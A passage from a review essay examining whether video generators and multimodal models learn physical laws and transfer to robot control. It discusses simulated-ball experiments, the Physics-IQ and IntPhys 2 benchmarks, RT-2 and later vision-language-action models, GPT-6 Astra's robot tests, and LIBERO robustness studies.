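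Motamed and colleagues also give the sceptics' argument that a model that only watches can't intervene, so it has trouble separating causes from things that merely occur together. In street footage, for example, moving windscreen wipers and wet roads often appear together. A model that has learned this pattern can continue such footage convincingly, but the pattern gives it no basis for predicting that a dry road stays dry when someone switches on the wipers. Zhu similarly distinguishes a passive predictor, which learns what usually follows the past frames, from an agent, which needs to know what follows the past frames and a particular action.

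### What counts as learning a law

Good predictions in familiar cases are weak evidence that a model has found a physical law, and unfamiliar cases are a better test. Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be before anyone had a law of gravity. Newton's law gave nearly the same orbits but also applied to tides and cannonballs.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, make this precise. They describe the world at moment t by a list of numbers z(t), such as a ball's position and speed. A law F determines how the state changes, and a rendering function R turns each state into a frame:

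z(t+1) = z(t) + δ·F(z(t))

frame(t) = R(z(t))

Here δ is the time between frames. For a ball rolling without friction, the speed is constant and the position changes at that speed. A model that has learned F can continue a video from any starting state, while a model that copies will imitate the training video with the most similar starting state. These models are hard to tell apart on examples well within the range of the training data, so Kang and colleagues tested models outside that range.

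### Balls, jars and bars

The team, from ByteDance and two universities, built a two-dimensional simulator and trained the video generators from scratch, so the models could not use physics learned from other footage. The simplest videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a thrown ball falling. The training sets held 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos, and the models had between 22.5 million and 310 million parameters. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. Software then compared the balls' speeds in the generated videos with those in the simulator.

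Scaling worked almost perfectly for sizes and speeds within the training range. For motion at constant speed, the average error in speed fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 with the largest. The software that measures speed has an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos, so little further improvement could be measured.

Outside that range, the largest model trained on the most data had an error of 0.427, about 36 times its error within the range. More data didn't reliably help. As the training set grew a hundredfold, the error of the 90-million-parameter model fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

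The models' mistakes seemed to come from copying their training examples. Models that had trained only on fast balls tended to speed up a slow one. When the training set also contained mirror images, with balls moving left, a slow ball moving right sometimes turned round after the first few frames. Models that had seen only red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square, and a red square into a red ball, in all 1,400 tests. In similar tests of other pairs of features, the models gave priority to colour, then size, then speed, then shape.

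Kang and colleagues also tested new combinations of familiar objects. Each video showed a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and sticks, falling and knocking into each other. The team kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged which of the generated videos were physically implausible.

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
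|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

These results come from the 456-million-parameter model. After training on 60 combinations, the 90-million-parameter model produced implausible videos for 24% of new ones, so increasing model size helped as well as increasing the variety of the training data.

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model: A Physical Law Perspective* concludes that scaling alone is not enough for a video model to discover physical laws. Its experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the training data fit more than one rule. If every ball in the data moves at a speed between 1 and 4, the data fit the law of inertia, but they also fit a rule that balls always move at speeds in that range. A person would choose inertia because of everything else they have seen, but these models had seen only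 the training videos.

Another experiment by Kang and colleagues also gives defenders of scaling some hope. When the training data left out a wide band of middle speeds, the models shifted balls in that band towards speeds seen in training, but as the gap narrowed, they mostly got the missing speeds right. Internet video covers far more situations than this simulator, so most everyday events would fall between training examples instead of beyond them. The risk is in rare events, which a household robot would sometimes encounter.

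### Where later work leaves that result

*Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) gives errors for the same kinds of test, including collisions. When the training data grew tenfold, the 310-million-parameter model's collision error outside the training range fell from 0.270 to 0.173. Scaling therefore helped, but the error was still about eleven times as large as inside the range. Some of the paper's figures match Kang and colleagues' to the third decimal place, so the two sets of results are probably not independent.

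The paper's own method, in which a language model writes a short program for how the objects move, does much better with far less data. With 10 or 100 videos to fit the program, it beat every video generator on constant motion outside the training range, including those trained on 3 million videos. The language model had presumably learned from its training text that objects keep moving at the same speed unless a force acts on them, and a line of code that adds speed times time to position works at any speed.

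Some facts are missing from video, however much of it there is. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), which looks for speed and direction in the internal activity of video generators, points out that a video doesn't determine an object's momentum or kinetic energy unless its mass is known. A steel ball and a foam ball painted to match look the same as they roll past. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all their balls the same density, but ran into a similar one. When a ball was within a pixel of the width of a gap, the video didn't show whether it would fit through. A robot could push a ball to learn about its mass or to see whether it fits.

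### Real experiments on film

Tests with simulated balls may be unfair to models that learned from real footage. For their benchmark, Physics-IQ, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 real experiments with solids, fluids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a row of dominoes falls until it reaches a rubber duck standing in the middle. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that clip, and generates the next five seconds.

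The score combines four comparisons between the generated and the real video. The simplest is

overlap = area that moves in both videos / area that moves in either

If the real dominoes stop halfway but all of the model's fall, the overlap is about one half. The other measures also account for when the motion happens, how much there is, and how closely the pixels match. The benchmark has no human baseline. A score of 100 means the generated video matches the first filming as closely as the second filming did.

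In January 2025, Google's VideoPoet scored highest of eight models on the Physics-IQ benchmark, with 29.5 out of 100. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, partly because it often cuts to another shot, which the benchmark penalizes heavily. Sora's videos were also the most lifelike. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was shown a real video and one of Sora's, it identified the fake only 55.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Across the eight models, realism and physics scores had no significant correlation, although eight is too few to rule one out. A video by Runway's Gen 3 shows most clearly how a model can produce realistic images but get the physics wrong. A burning match is lowered towards a glass of water, and when the flame touches the surface, a candle appears and the match lights it. Each frame looks good, but the sequence is impossible.

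*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on the original benchmark have since risen to 62.6. The method that reached this score uses V-JEPA 2, the embedding predictor that LeCun helped build, to steer a video generator towards more plausible continuations.

Rädsch and colleagues also found that the benchmark measures several things besides physics. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear or wrong descriptions. One description left out how fast a tennis ball was rolling towards a rubber duck, and in one model's video the ball stopped short of it. About 59 videos, some of them among the 69, contained motion unrelated to the experiment. The team rewrote the descriptions, removed the unrelated motion and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. The table compares the original and revised benchmarks for six models.

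| Model | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Sora 2's score doubled mainly because the new descriptions stopped it from moving the camera. It had scored 42.8 on the original test in October 2025, soon after its release, but 13.5 by December. Its pixel error had grown more than eightfold, as one would expect if the whole picture had begun to move. OpenAI may have changed the model or the software around it. Whatever the cause, the drop is weak evidence of how much physics Sora 2 had learned.

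*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that a model may also show an apple falling because the prompt says it falls, and not because the model has captured how objects move. Developers often have a language model expand the prompt first. NVIDIA reports that its Cosmos 3 leads the open models on Physics-IQ, but Rädsch and colleagues point out that the official entry used prompts written by such a system. In their own test, expanding the prompts with Claude Opus 4.8 added only about one point to the smaller Cosmos 3 Nano's score, so prompt expansion probably doesn't explain much of Cosmos 3's result.

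Even on the corrected test, all six models scored between 25 and 35. A method that searches for good continuations can do much better, but the generators themselves are far from reproducing simple experiments.

### Telling possible from impossible

IntPhys 2, which Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, avoids the difficulty of scoring generated video by testing whether a model can tell possible and impossible versions of a simulated scene apart. The method comes from research on infants, who look longer at events that shouldn't happen. The impossible scenes break four principles listed on Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*: objects don't vanish (permanence), change their shape or colour (immutability), jump from place to place (continuity) or pass through each other (solidity).

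In the first round of tests, people were almost always right, while most models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. These included multimodal models that answer in words and models that learn by predicting video. Some had done much better on an earlier, simpler version, so the moving cameras and cluttered backgrounds seem to be part of the difficulty. Meta keeps the answers for 344 of the videos private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

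Kang and colleagues' results suggest one reason for this failure. A generator that turns a blue ball into a blue square violates immutability itself, so its predictions are a poor guide to whether another video does.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa's experiment, in which a transformer predicted orbits accurately but did not recover Newton's law, is the cleanest test of whether accurate prediction leads to a law, because everyone knows the law in question. The network had trained on about ten million simulated solar systems, and Vafa and colleagues then gave it only a small number of examples of the force on a planet. If it had organized its knowledge of orbits around gravity, those should have been enough, because Newton's law takes only two masses and a distance:

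F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

The strange formulas came from a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of predictions. The same program found Newton's law when it was given predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions, so the program did not cause the strange formulas.

The data may explain part of the failure. A planet's own mass, m₂, has almost no effect on its orbit, so orbits reveal little about it, just as a video of a rolling ball reveals little about the ball's weight. But a network that had learned gravity would still have got the dependence on distance right.

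The same team found something similar in Othello. A network trained on lists of moves kept track mainly of the parts of the board that determine which moves are legal next. With further training, it tended to treat two different boards as the same if they allowed the same moves. Spiegel, in The Gradient, gives an example of a rule such a network can learn: if square B4 has not come up before A4 in the list, B4 is empty. This is true often enough to help with prediction, but not in every game. Larger models trained on more varied data might rely less on such rules.

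### Tasks nobody trained the models for

Robert Geirhos, a senior researcher on Physics-IQ, also co-wrote the most optimistic work on video models, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). The team asked whether video generators might develop as language models did, which learned to translate and summarize without separate training for each task. They gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and an instruction and let it generate a video. Veo 3 could outline the edges of objects, remove a background, or slide a red circle through a maze to a green one, though nobody had trained it specifically for any of these tasks.

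The researchers generated 18,384 videos and found fast progress between versions. On five-by-five mazes, Veo 2 found a correct path within ten tries 14% of the time, and Veo 3, released a few months later, did so 78% of the time. If all the mazes were equally hard, 78% within ten tries would mean about 14% on a single try, and a robot usually gets only one. Specialized systems were still better at most of the classic vision tasks. At tracing edges, for instance, Veo 3 scored 0.77, while the best dedicated system scored 0.90.

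Wiedemer and colleagues' evidence is weakest on physics. They show Veo 3 handling buoyancy, air resistance and flammable materials, but they made only twelve videos for each of these tasks and judged success themselves, on their own company's model. They left measuring physics to other benchmarks. Prompt wording also changed the results by as much as 64 percentage points on one task, completing a symmetrical pattern.

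Veo's software also passes every prompt through a language model, which probably solved some of the puzzles, such as Sudoku, before the video model ran. The team found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the picture, so Veo's results on those tasks probably came from the video model.

A year later, *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) reported that two current video models, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, the ability GPT-3 had become famous for. One test used a colour change that the researchers invented so that it would not be in the training data. Given only a written description of the rule, Omni produced output as far from the right answer as the unchanged picture. A single example lowered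 the error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts, and four examples did better than one in 28 of them.

An example showing only the finished picture helped almost as much as a full before-and-after pair. This suggests that the first example mostly showed Omni what kind of output to produce, and that only the later improvements involved learning a rule. In the test closest to physics, a ball rolls over sloping obstacles into one of three containers. Errors fell with the first two or three examples, then rose as more were added. Hochlehnert and colleagues think the models sometimes blend the scenes of several examples, or lose detail when many examples share one frame. This resembles the copying that Kang and colleagues saw, though the models here are much larger. Hochlehnert's team also grants that video models don't yet match specialized systems.

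### Levine's cave

Sergey Levine gave the best-known explanation for why video models lag behind language models in a June 2025 essay, "Language Models in Plato's Cave". The forum user latentnumber (2025) quotes the passage that sets up the puzzle in a post of the same title. Scientists prefer simple theories that explain a lot, so if a simple training method gives a language model abilities like those of the human mind, one might suppose that the brain uses a similar method. The method should then work on other data too, and predicting the next frame of a video should produce at least as much intelligence as predicting the next word. Levine argued that it plainly had not at the time, even though video contains far more information than text.

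Levine's answer is that text already contains the results of human thinking. People have done the perceiving and reasoning behind a written proof, recipe or argument, and a model that learns to predict the text learns to reproduce some of that reasoning. He compares this to scanning a brain indirectly, through the person's writing. A video of a kitchen shows the things people reason about but not their reasoning. Huh and colleagues use Plato's cave to describe text and pictures as shadows of the same world, while Levine uses it to argue that language models learn from the shadows cast by human minds. In his view, a machine that is to be as adaptable as a person will have to learn from its own experience of the world.

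The experiment with programs fits this explanation well. A network trained on three million videos of rolling balls did not learn the law of inertia, but a language model could supply it because Newton and thousands of textbook writers had already written it down.

One reply is that Levine wrote too early. Video models have since begun to learn from examples, as language models did in 2020, and Hochlehnert and colleagues ask whether intelligence develops the same way in generative models of every medium. Their results counter his observation that video models had shown few general abilities better than his explanation for it, because the models improved most on tasks like labelling the joints of a body and least consistently on reasoning.

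He also draws too sharp a contrast between text and video. Much of the video on the internet shows people solving problems, and someone filming a repair decides what to show and in which order. Such footage contains some of the results of human thinking, though not the reasons behind each step. Text also contains some information about the physical world, as Zhu pointed out in reply to LeCun.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that models trained on text can go beyond that text when a computer can check each attempt. Physical skills can't be checked as easily, so a model learning them would depend more on the first-hand experience that Levine recommends.

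The most important reply for claim (b) is that a model could train on both text and video. It could learn reasoning from the text and what falling objects look like from the video, then use each to correct the other. Levine's essay doesn't rule this out, and his company builds its robots on models first trained on text and images. But if the new video models get their general abilities from the text in their training, the video contributes less than its quantity suggests, and adding more video will not improve models' grasp of physics the way adding more text improved their grasp of language. Hochlehnert and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on video alone would learn from examples at all.

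## Do multimodal models carry over to robots?

Levine's company is one of many that build robots on models first trained on text and images. Claim (b) implies that this should work well, because if recorded human media can supply most of what a system needs to know about the world, a model trained on enough of it should need fairly little practice with a body. Until this year, the evidence came mainly from VLAs, which developers train further on robot data. Since GPT-6 Astra's release in September, researchers have also connected general-purpose models directly to robots.

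### How RT-2 turned words into movements

Google's vision-language model PaLM-E could take an image of a table and output an instruction such as "move the blue block to the left", which a second, much smaller network turned into movements. In 2023, according to Lee, the RT-2 team removed the small network and trained the large model to output the movements itself.

RT-2 takes a picture from the robot's camera and a question, such as what action the robot should take to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, whose photograph is on the counter. It answers with a string of numbers like "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The first number marks whether the task is finished. The next three give the gripper's movement along three axes, the three after that give its rotation, and the last gives how far it should open.

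RT-2 divides the range of each movement into 256 steps, so that each step can be a token. If the range were five centimetres either way (a made-up figure), each step would be about 0.4 mm, 128 would mean staying put, 91 would mean 1.4 cm in one direction and 241 would mean 4.4 cm in the other. After the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture and the model gets the same question again. A task can take dozens of rounds.

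Since movements were now text, the team could train RT-2 with the same next-token loss as any language model. They also kept web data in the training mix, including questions about ordinary pictures, alongside the 130,000 robot demonstrations. This method, called co-training, is meant to stop the model from losing what it learned in pretraining.

The robot took the can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she had not appeared in any robot recording. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2 and later co-founded Physical Intelligence, recalled that this was when it "clicked" for the team that knowledge from the internet could be connected to a robot's movements.

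### What the web training adds

The RT-2 team also trained versions of the model with parts of the training method left out, then tested them on objects, backgrounds and rooms that were not in the robot data.

| Parameters | Training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Robot data only | 9% |
| 5 billion | Web pretraining, then robot data | 42% |
| 5 billion | Web pretraining, then web and robot data together | 44% |
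| 55 billion | Web pretraining, then robot data | 52% |
| 55 billion | Web pretraining, then web and robot data together | 63% |

The jump from 9% to 42% exaggerates the value of web pretraining, because a network with five billion parameters is far too big to train from scratch on 130,000 demonstrations. RT-1, Google's earlier robot model, had only 35 million parameters, learned mostly from robot data and reached 32% on the same kind of test. The best RT-2 roughly doubled that rate, still a large gain. The bigger model also did better than the smaller one with either kind of training, as scaling advocates would expect.

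But RT-2 didn't learn any new movements from the web. It could apply the skills it learned from demonstrations to unfamiliar things and follow instructions that nobody had given a robot before.

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence ran a more detailed comparison with π0.5, a VLA meant to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. Only 2.4% of its training examples, about 400 hours, came from mobile robots doing household tasks. Most of the rest came from other kinds of robot, captioned pictures and questions about images. The company retrained the model several times, leaving out a different source each time. Without the data from other robots and other settings, performance fell on every kind of test. Leaving out the web data hurt performance most when the robot had to find an object that wasn't in its robot data, and less when the object was familiar.

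A month later the company showed how easily robot training can damage this knowledge. Many VLAs attach a small network for movement to the large vision-language model. The small network's outputs are nearly random at first, and if its errors also adjust the large model, the robot gets worse at following instructions. When the large model was frozen completely, the robot failed altogether. A stop-gradient between the two networks, the same device V-JEPA 2 uses to prevent collapse, worked by keeping those errors from changing the large model. Meanwhile, the large model learned a simplified, tokenized version of the movements along with its usual web questions.

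The frozen model's failure is evidence against the strongest form of (b). Web training produced representations good enough to name objects in a picture, but the model could not use them to steer an arm among those objects until training on robot data had changed them.

Physical Intelligence also tested Levine's prediction that a model which already controls robots will learn more from watching people. In December 2025 it reported that adding video of people nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the video. The video hardly helped unless the model had first trained on a wide variety of robot data. The result supports Levine's prediction and also fits Malik's view, though the effect came from increasing the amount and variety of data.

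### A slow model that plans and a fast one that moves

The largest RT-2 ran on four chips outside the robot and issued one to three commands a second, according to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. A cup that rolls off a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in 0.43 seconds, so RT-2 would have had time for one command at most. GPT-6 Astra is slower still, pausing for seconds at a time to work out its next movement.

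Most robot builders therefore use two models. A large one, often called System 2, interprets the instruction, chooses the next step and checks whether the last step worked. A small one, System 1, turns camera images into movements many times a second. The π0 family, for example, produces commands in short sequences, at up to 50 commands a second.

The large model's hardest task is often detecting when a step is finished. Google tests its planning model on this, for instance on when to stop pouring coffee. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports an accuracy of 91.3% and an average error of 0.96 seconds. At a pouring rate of 30 millilitres a second, an error of that length would mean nearly 30 millilitres too much or too little.

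A general-purpose model can also be the planner. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a joint research team had GPT-6 Astra review the movements that π0.5 proposed and correct them before the robot carried them out. This worked much better than either model alone, but it used a lot of tokens. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) found that the same pairing had a 48% success rate on a subset of RoboDojo, a benchmark of tabletop tasks. Over 50 attempts, the pairing used 625 million tokens, compared with 1.13 billion when Astra controlled the arm alone. By the joint team's rule of thumb of a dollar per million tokens, each attempt would cost about $12 with the pairing and $23 with Astra alone.

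### Brackets in a car factory

On November 10, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada calls its most capable VLA in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). In the headline test, Apollo 2 humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany moved loose metal brackets from bins into containers in the order the line needed. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), another model followed the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and five-fingered hands, and 96% of attempts succeeded.

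This was real work on a working line, which makes it better evidence than most robot demonstrations. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not say how many attempts there were, how long they took or how fast the line ran. If the robots had failed once in 25 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 80%. The brackets are also rigid and the parts are known in advance, so the trial didn't test soft or unfamiliar objects, or a rearranged room.

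Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over earlier models, but those gains don't show how high the rates are. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists some rates for the previous version. It succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in, which also requires lining up the thread. It succeeded 32% of the time with a dustpan, 40% with a ziplock bag and 44% at tying a bin bag. If the previous version was the baseline, even doubling those last three rates would only bring them to between 64% and 88%.

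### A simulated humanoid and real arms

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models that had not been adapted into VLAs. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, by writing and running code. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

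GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. Every model succeeded every time at walking to a goal. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, and it succeeded in 21 of the other 60 episodes. Nine models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

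Because the scenes are new, this is a fair test of whether a skill transfers to a different room. However, it runs in a simulator, so it doesn't test real friction, wear or the danger of hurting someone, and dropping a dish has no consequences.

Real robot arms are harder to control. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests models on 16 two-armed tasks, with 30 attempts at each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 40% of the time on a real robot without any demonstrations. It was dependable at simple picking and placing but failed every attempt at some of the tasks that required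 exact alignment.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks on one benchmark, and that each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in tokens. Playground calculates that the model would finish nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continues, but about a quarter of them at the pace of the last two years. The faster projection extrapolates from only three months of progress, and Playground has a commercial interest because it sells robot evaluations.

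### How a score above 90% can fall to zero

A robot may score high on a benchmark without having learned the task. LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks from 2023, became the standard test for VLAs, and by 2025 many scored above 90%. Developers train on 50 demonstrations of each task and test on the same tasks, with the objects in slightly different places.

Two teams changed more than that in October 2025. For LIBERO-Plus, Senyu Fei and colleagues varied seven things, including the camera angle, the lighting, the arm's starting position and the wording of the instructions. Modest changes cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. LIBERO-PRO moved or replaced objects and changed the instructions, and models that had scored above 90% fell to 0%. Some still made the grasping motion after the researchers had replaced the target with another object. Others made the same movements as before when the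 instruction was gibberish.

This happens because the training data don't require anything better. In most of LIBERO's task sets, each arrangement of objects comes with only one instruction. Write the policy as π(image, instruction). If the image already reveals which task it is, a policy that ignores the words has the same training loss as one that follows them:

π(image, instruction) = π(image)

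The same applies to position. If the bowl never moves more than a few centimetres in the demonstrations, a policy can usually succeed by replaying an average reach, and it will look as good as one that locates the bowl. Kang's video generators had the same problem when all the balls in their training data moved within one range of speeds. A web-pretrained model can already tell a bowl from a plate, but further training on such narrow data does not train it to use that ability.

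Newer models hold up much better. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score on LIBERO-PRO and two longer versions of LIBERO. Its weights stayed fixed, but before the test it studied the available demonstrations and wrote itself notes, reference movements and small programs. It was also allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps. A model that looks at the scene after each movement and adjusts is unlikely to keep grasping where there is no object.

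The package helped less as the tasks moved away from the demonstrations. Allowing ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled Astra's score on RoboDojo, to 81.9%. Its score under the normal limit roughly agrees with the 26.9% that Zhou and colleagues measured. Extra steps let a simulated robot retry after a failure, but a real robot may already have broken something. The joint research team found that on real robots, safety and mechanical limits made it hard to raise success rates by allowing more time.

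Zhou and colleagues then built a different kind of perturbation test, LIBERO-GeoMotion. It uses LIBERO's objects and simple instructions, but the robot has to combine turning and moving, align objects exactly and anticipate collisions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11.1% of attempts. So the best general models have largely overcome the failure to follow instructions and notice changes that made the 2025 VLAs collapse, and their remaining failures are in working out how to move.

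### Starting from language or starting from video

Some researchers think the VLA recipe starts from the wrong model. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, wrote in December 2025 that building VLAs on vision-language models "feels wrong". He argued that most of the parameters in a vision-language model serve language and general knowledge instead of physics, and that training it to answer questions about pictures teaches its vision encoder to discard small details that robot hands need. He saw no reason for a VLA to improve as its vision-language model gets bigger, and he was betting on video models instead.

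LeCun also dismisses VLAs, because he wants a robot to predict the results of its actions before it chooses one. But while Fan complains that vision-language models discard too much detail, LeCun thinks a good encoder discards any detail it can't predict.

Fan's alternative is the world-action model. A VLA maps what the robot sees, o, and the instruction, l, straight to an action a. A world-action model predicts the next view, o′, along with the action. The joint probability splits into two parts:

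p(o′, a | o, l) = p(o′ | o, l) × p(a | o, o′, l)

The first part is predicting what the scene will look like as the task goes on, which the model can learn from any video of people or robots doing things. The second is working out which movement leads from the present view to the next one. This needs robot data but is easier, because the two images partly show the movement. When the robot is running, the model generates a short stretch of future video together with the matching movements. The robot carries them out, real camera images replace the generated ones, and the model predicts again.

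Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains*, define the category more broadly, as any model that makes the expected outcome of an action explicit. The model can predict a contact or a risk score instead of video, if that prediction changes what the robot does next. They see this as the main advantage over a VLA, which may choose a good movement without showing the expected outcome. An engineer can compare a predicted outcome with the real one to see where the robot went wrong.

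Nvidia ran the best-known head-to-head test itself. In February 2026 the company introduced DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter controller built on a video generator, and reported that on real robots the controller did more than twice as well as leading VLAs on new tasks and in new places. It also improved by more than 42% on unfamiliar tasks after 10 to 20 minutes of video from people or other robots, with no record of the movements. But even after considerable engineering, it updated its plan only seven times a second.

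The comparison is less one-sided when VLAs have broad training. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, a robustness study from March 2026, tested both kinds of model on altered benchmarks. One world-action model scored about 82% on LIBERO-Plus, far above the earlier VLAs. π0.5 was comparably robust on some tasks, which the study attributes to its large and varied robot data. Video pretraining may therefore be an easier way to get robustness that robot data can also provide. Neither approach solves the stuck jar lid problem, since predicted images don't show force either.

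Predictions that vision-language-action models (VLAs) would die out look premature, since one is sorting brackets at Mercedes. General language models now hold first and second place in Playground's index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every dedicated robot model, whether it started from language or from video. This is a bigger problem for Fan's argument, because he expected little from scaling models tuned to answer questions about pictures. But GPT-6 Astra is a poor example of such a model, since its pretraining included first-person video and teleoperated robot data, as Vedder noted.

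### Evidence for scaling, and for Malik

The best evidence that general ability carries over to robots is that models that are better at programming also tend to be better at controlling robots. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two skills. Models mostly control robots by writing code, so a lab that improves a model's coding also improves its robot control without trying to.

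The newest models do better on robot tasks than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points above the trend, which means about nine times the odds of outscoring a rival on the trend line. Controlling for general intelligence scores hardly shrinks the gap. Playground believes the labs have been training their models specifically for robots, though it says public results can't establish the cause. If it is right, the biggest recent gains came from a kind of data that is secondary according to (b).

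A small study avoids this problem by using a model from before the labs' push into robotics. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026) put GPT-5.1 in charge of a two-wheeled robot with a camera and told it to find a toy penguin and touch it. The model could only tell the robot to drive forward, reverse or turn. In one run the robot drove so far that the penguin, which had been slightly to the left, disappeared from view. The model inferred that the toy was now off to the left and turned that way. It touched the penguin in four of five trials, and in the fifth the robot got stuck against a table leg it could not feel. When the task was to knock the penguin over, it succeeded in two of five. The study had only ten trials, but it shows that some knowledge of how a view changes with movement can come from text and pictures alone.

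Malik can point to the trouble these models have controlling a robot's joints directly. The research collaboration found that Astra did worse when it had to set joint angles than when it could say where the gripper should go. A gripper's position is easy to describe in words and coordinates, but an elbow angle only makes sense in relation to the rest of the arm. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies how the company's models could be misused, had also found this pattern before GPT-6 Astra came out. Models mostly failed when they drove the joints themselves and did much better when they supervised an already trained controller.

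In humanoids, such a controller is often a third layer, System 0, which keeps the robot upright. The Galbot Team's Astra, which used pretrained whole-body controllers, beat the baseline methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks. Such controllers usually learn by trial and error in simulation, as Malik's four-legged robots did, rather than from text. A humanoid that carries a box to a shelf under a language model's control therefore relies on the kind of learning that Malik recommends. The model could not use the body without a controller trained this way, but this doesn't show that the model needed such learning to become intelligent, which is Malik's larger claim.

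Lack of touch sensing has been less of an obstacle than Malik or Brooks expected, at least for some tasks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he thought inserting a key would require force sensing until he saw robots do it with cameras and more demonstrations.

The two views differ on what another round of scaling will fix. The joint research team lists several faults in GPT-6 Astra. It often can't tell whether a step has physically succeeded, or why one failed. It can lose track of changes it caused, such as a refrigerator door left open, and the scene may change by the time it finishes reasoning. Keeping track of a door takes memory and attention, which have generally improved in larger models. Judging from a camera image whether a plug is fully seated is closer to what Malik means by perception for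 action, and the performance of Astra's successors will show whether more of the same training is enough.

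## Do multimodal models understand people?

A household robot also has to deal with the people in the house. It may need to notice that someone is reaching for the same cup, or that the person who asked for help no longer wants it. Malik includes theories of mind, meaning ideas about what other people believe and want, among the things a broad AI needs. In the passage he quotes, Smith and Gasser argue that human intelligence is flexible partly because people begin life as babies among other people as well as objects.

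### Why recordings might be poor teachers

Critics expect multimodal models to struggle to understand people, partly because people learn about each other by interacting. A baby learns who comes when it cries, and a child who hides a toy learns where her brother looks for it. Yejin Choi, an AI researcher and longtime critic of relying on scaling, made a similar point at Davos in January. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), she said that a baby is "in the deployment mode" from the day it is born. Language models, by contrast, learn passively from whatever data they get, and their training ends before deployment.

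The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Patricia Kuhl and colleagues published in 2003. American babies of about nine months played with Mandarin speakers in a dozen sessions and learned to tell two Mandarin speech sounds apart. Babies who watched or heard recordings of the same speakers showed no measurable learning. But speech recognition software learns to distinguish such sounds from recordings alone, so a machine doesn't necessarily need the live interaction that a baby needs.

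The critics' other reason is that much of what people tell each other isn't in their words. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how people recognize friendship. Long pauses are awkward between strangers but not between friends, and friends' laughter overlaps more. Listeners can judge the quality of a relationship from a recording even after researchers digitally remove the words.

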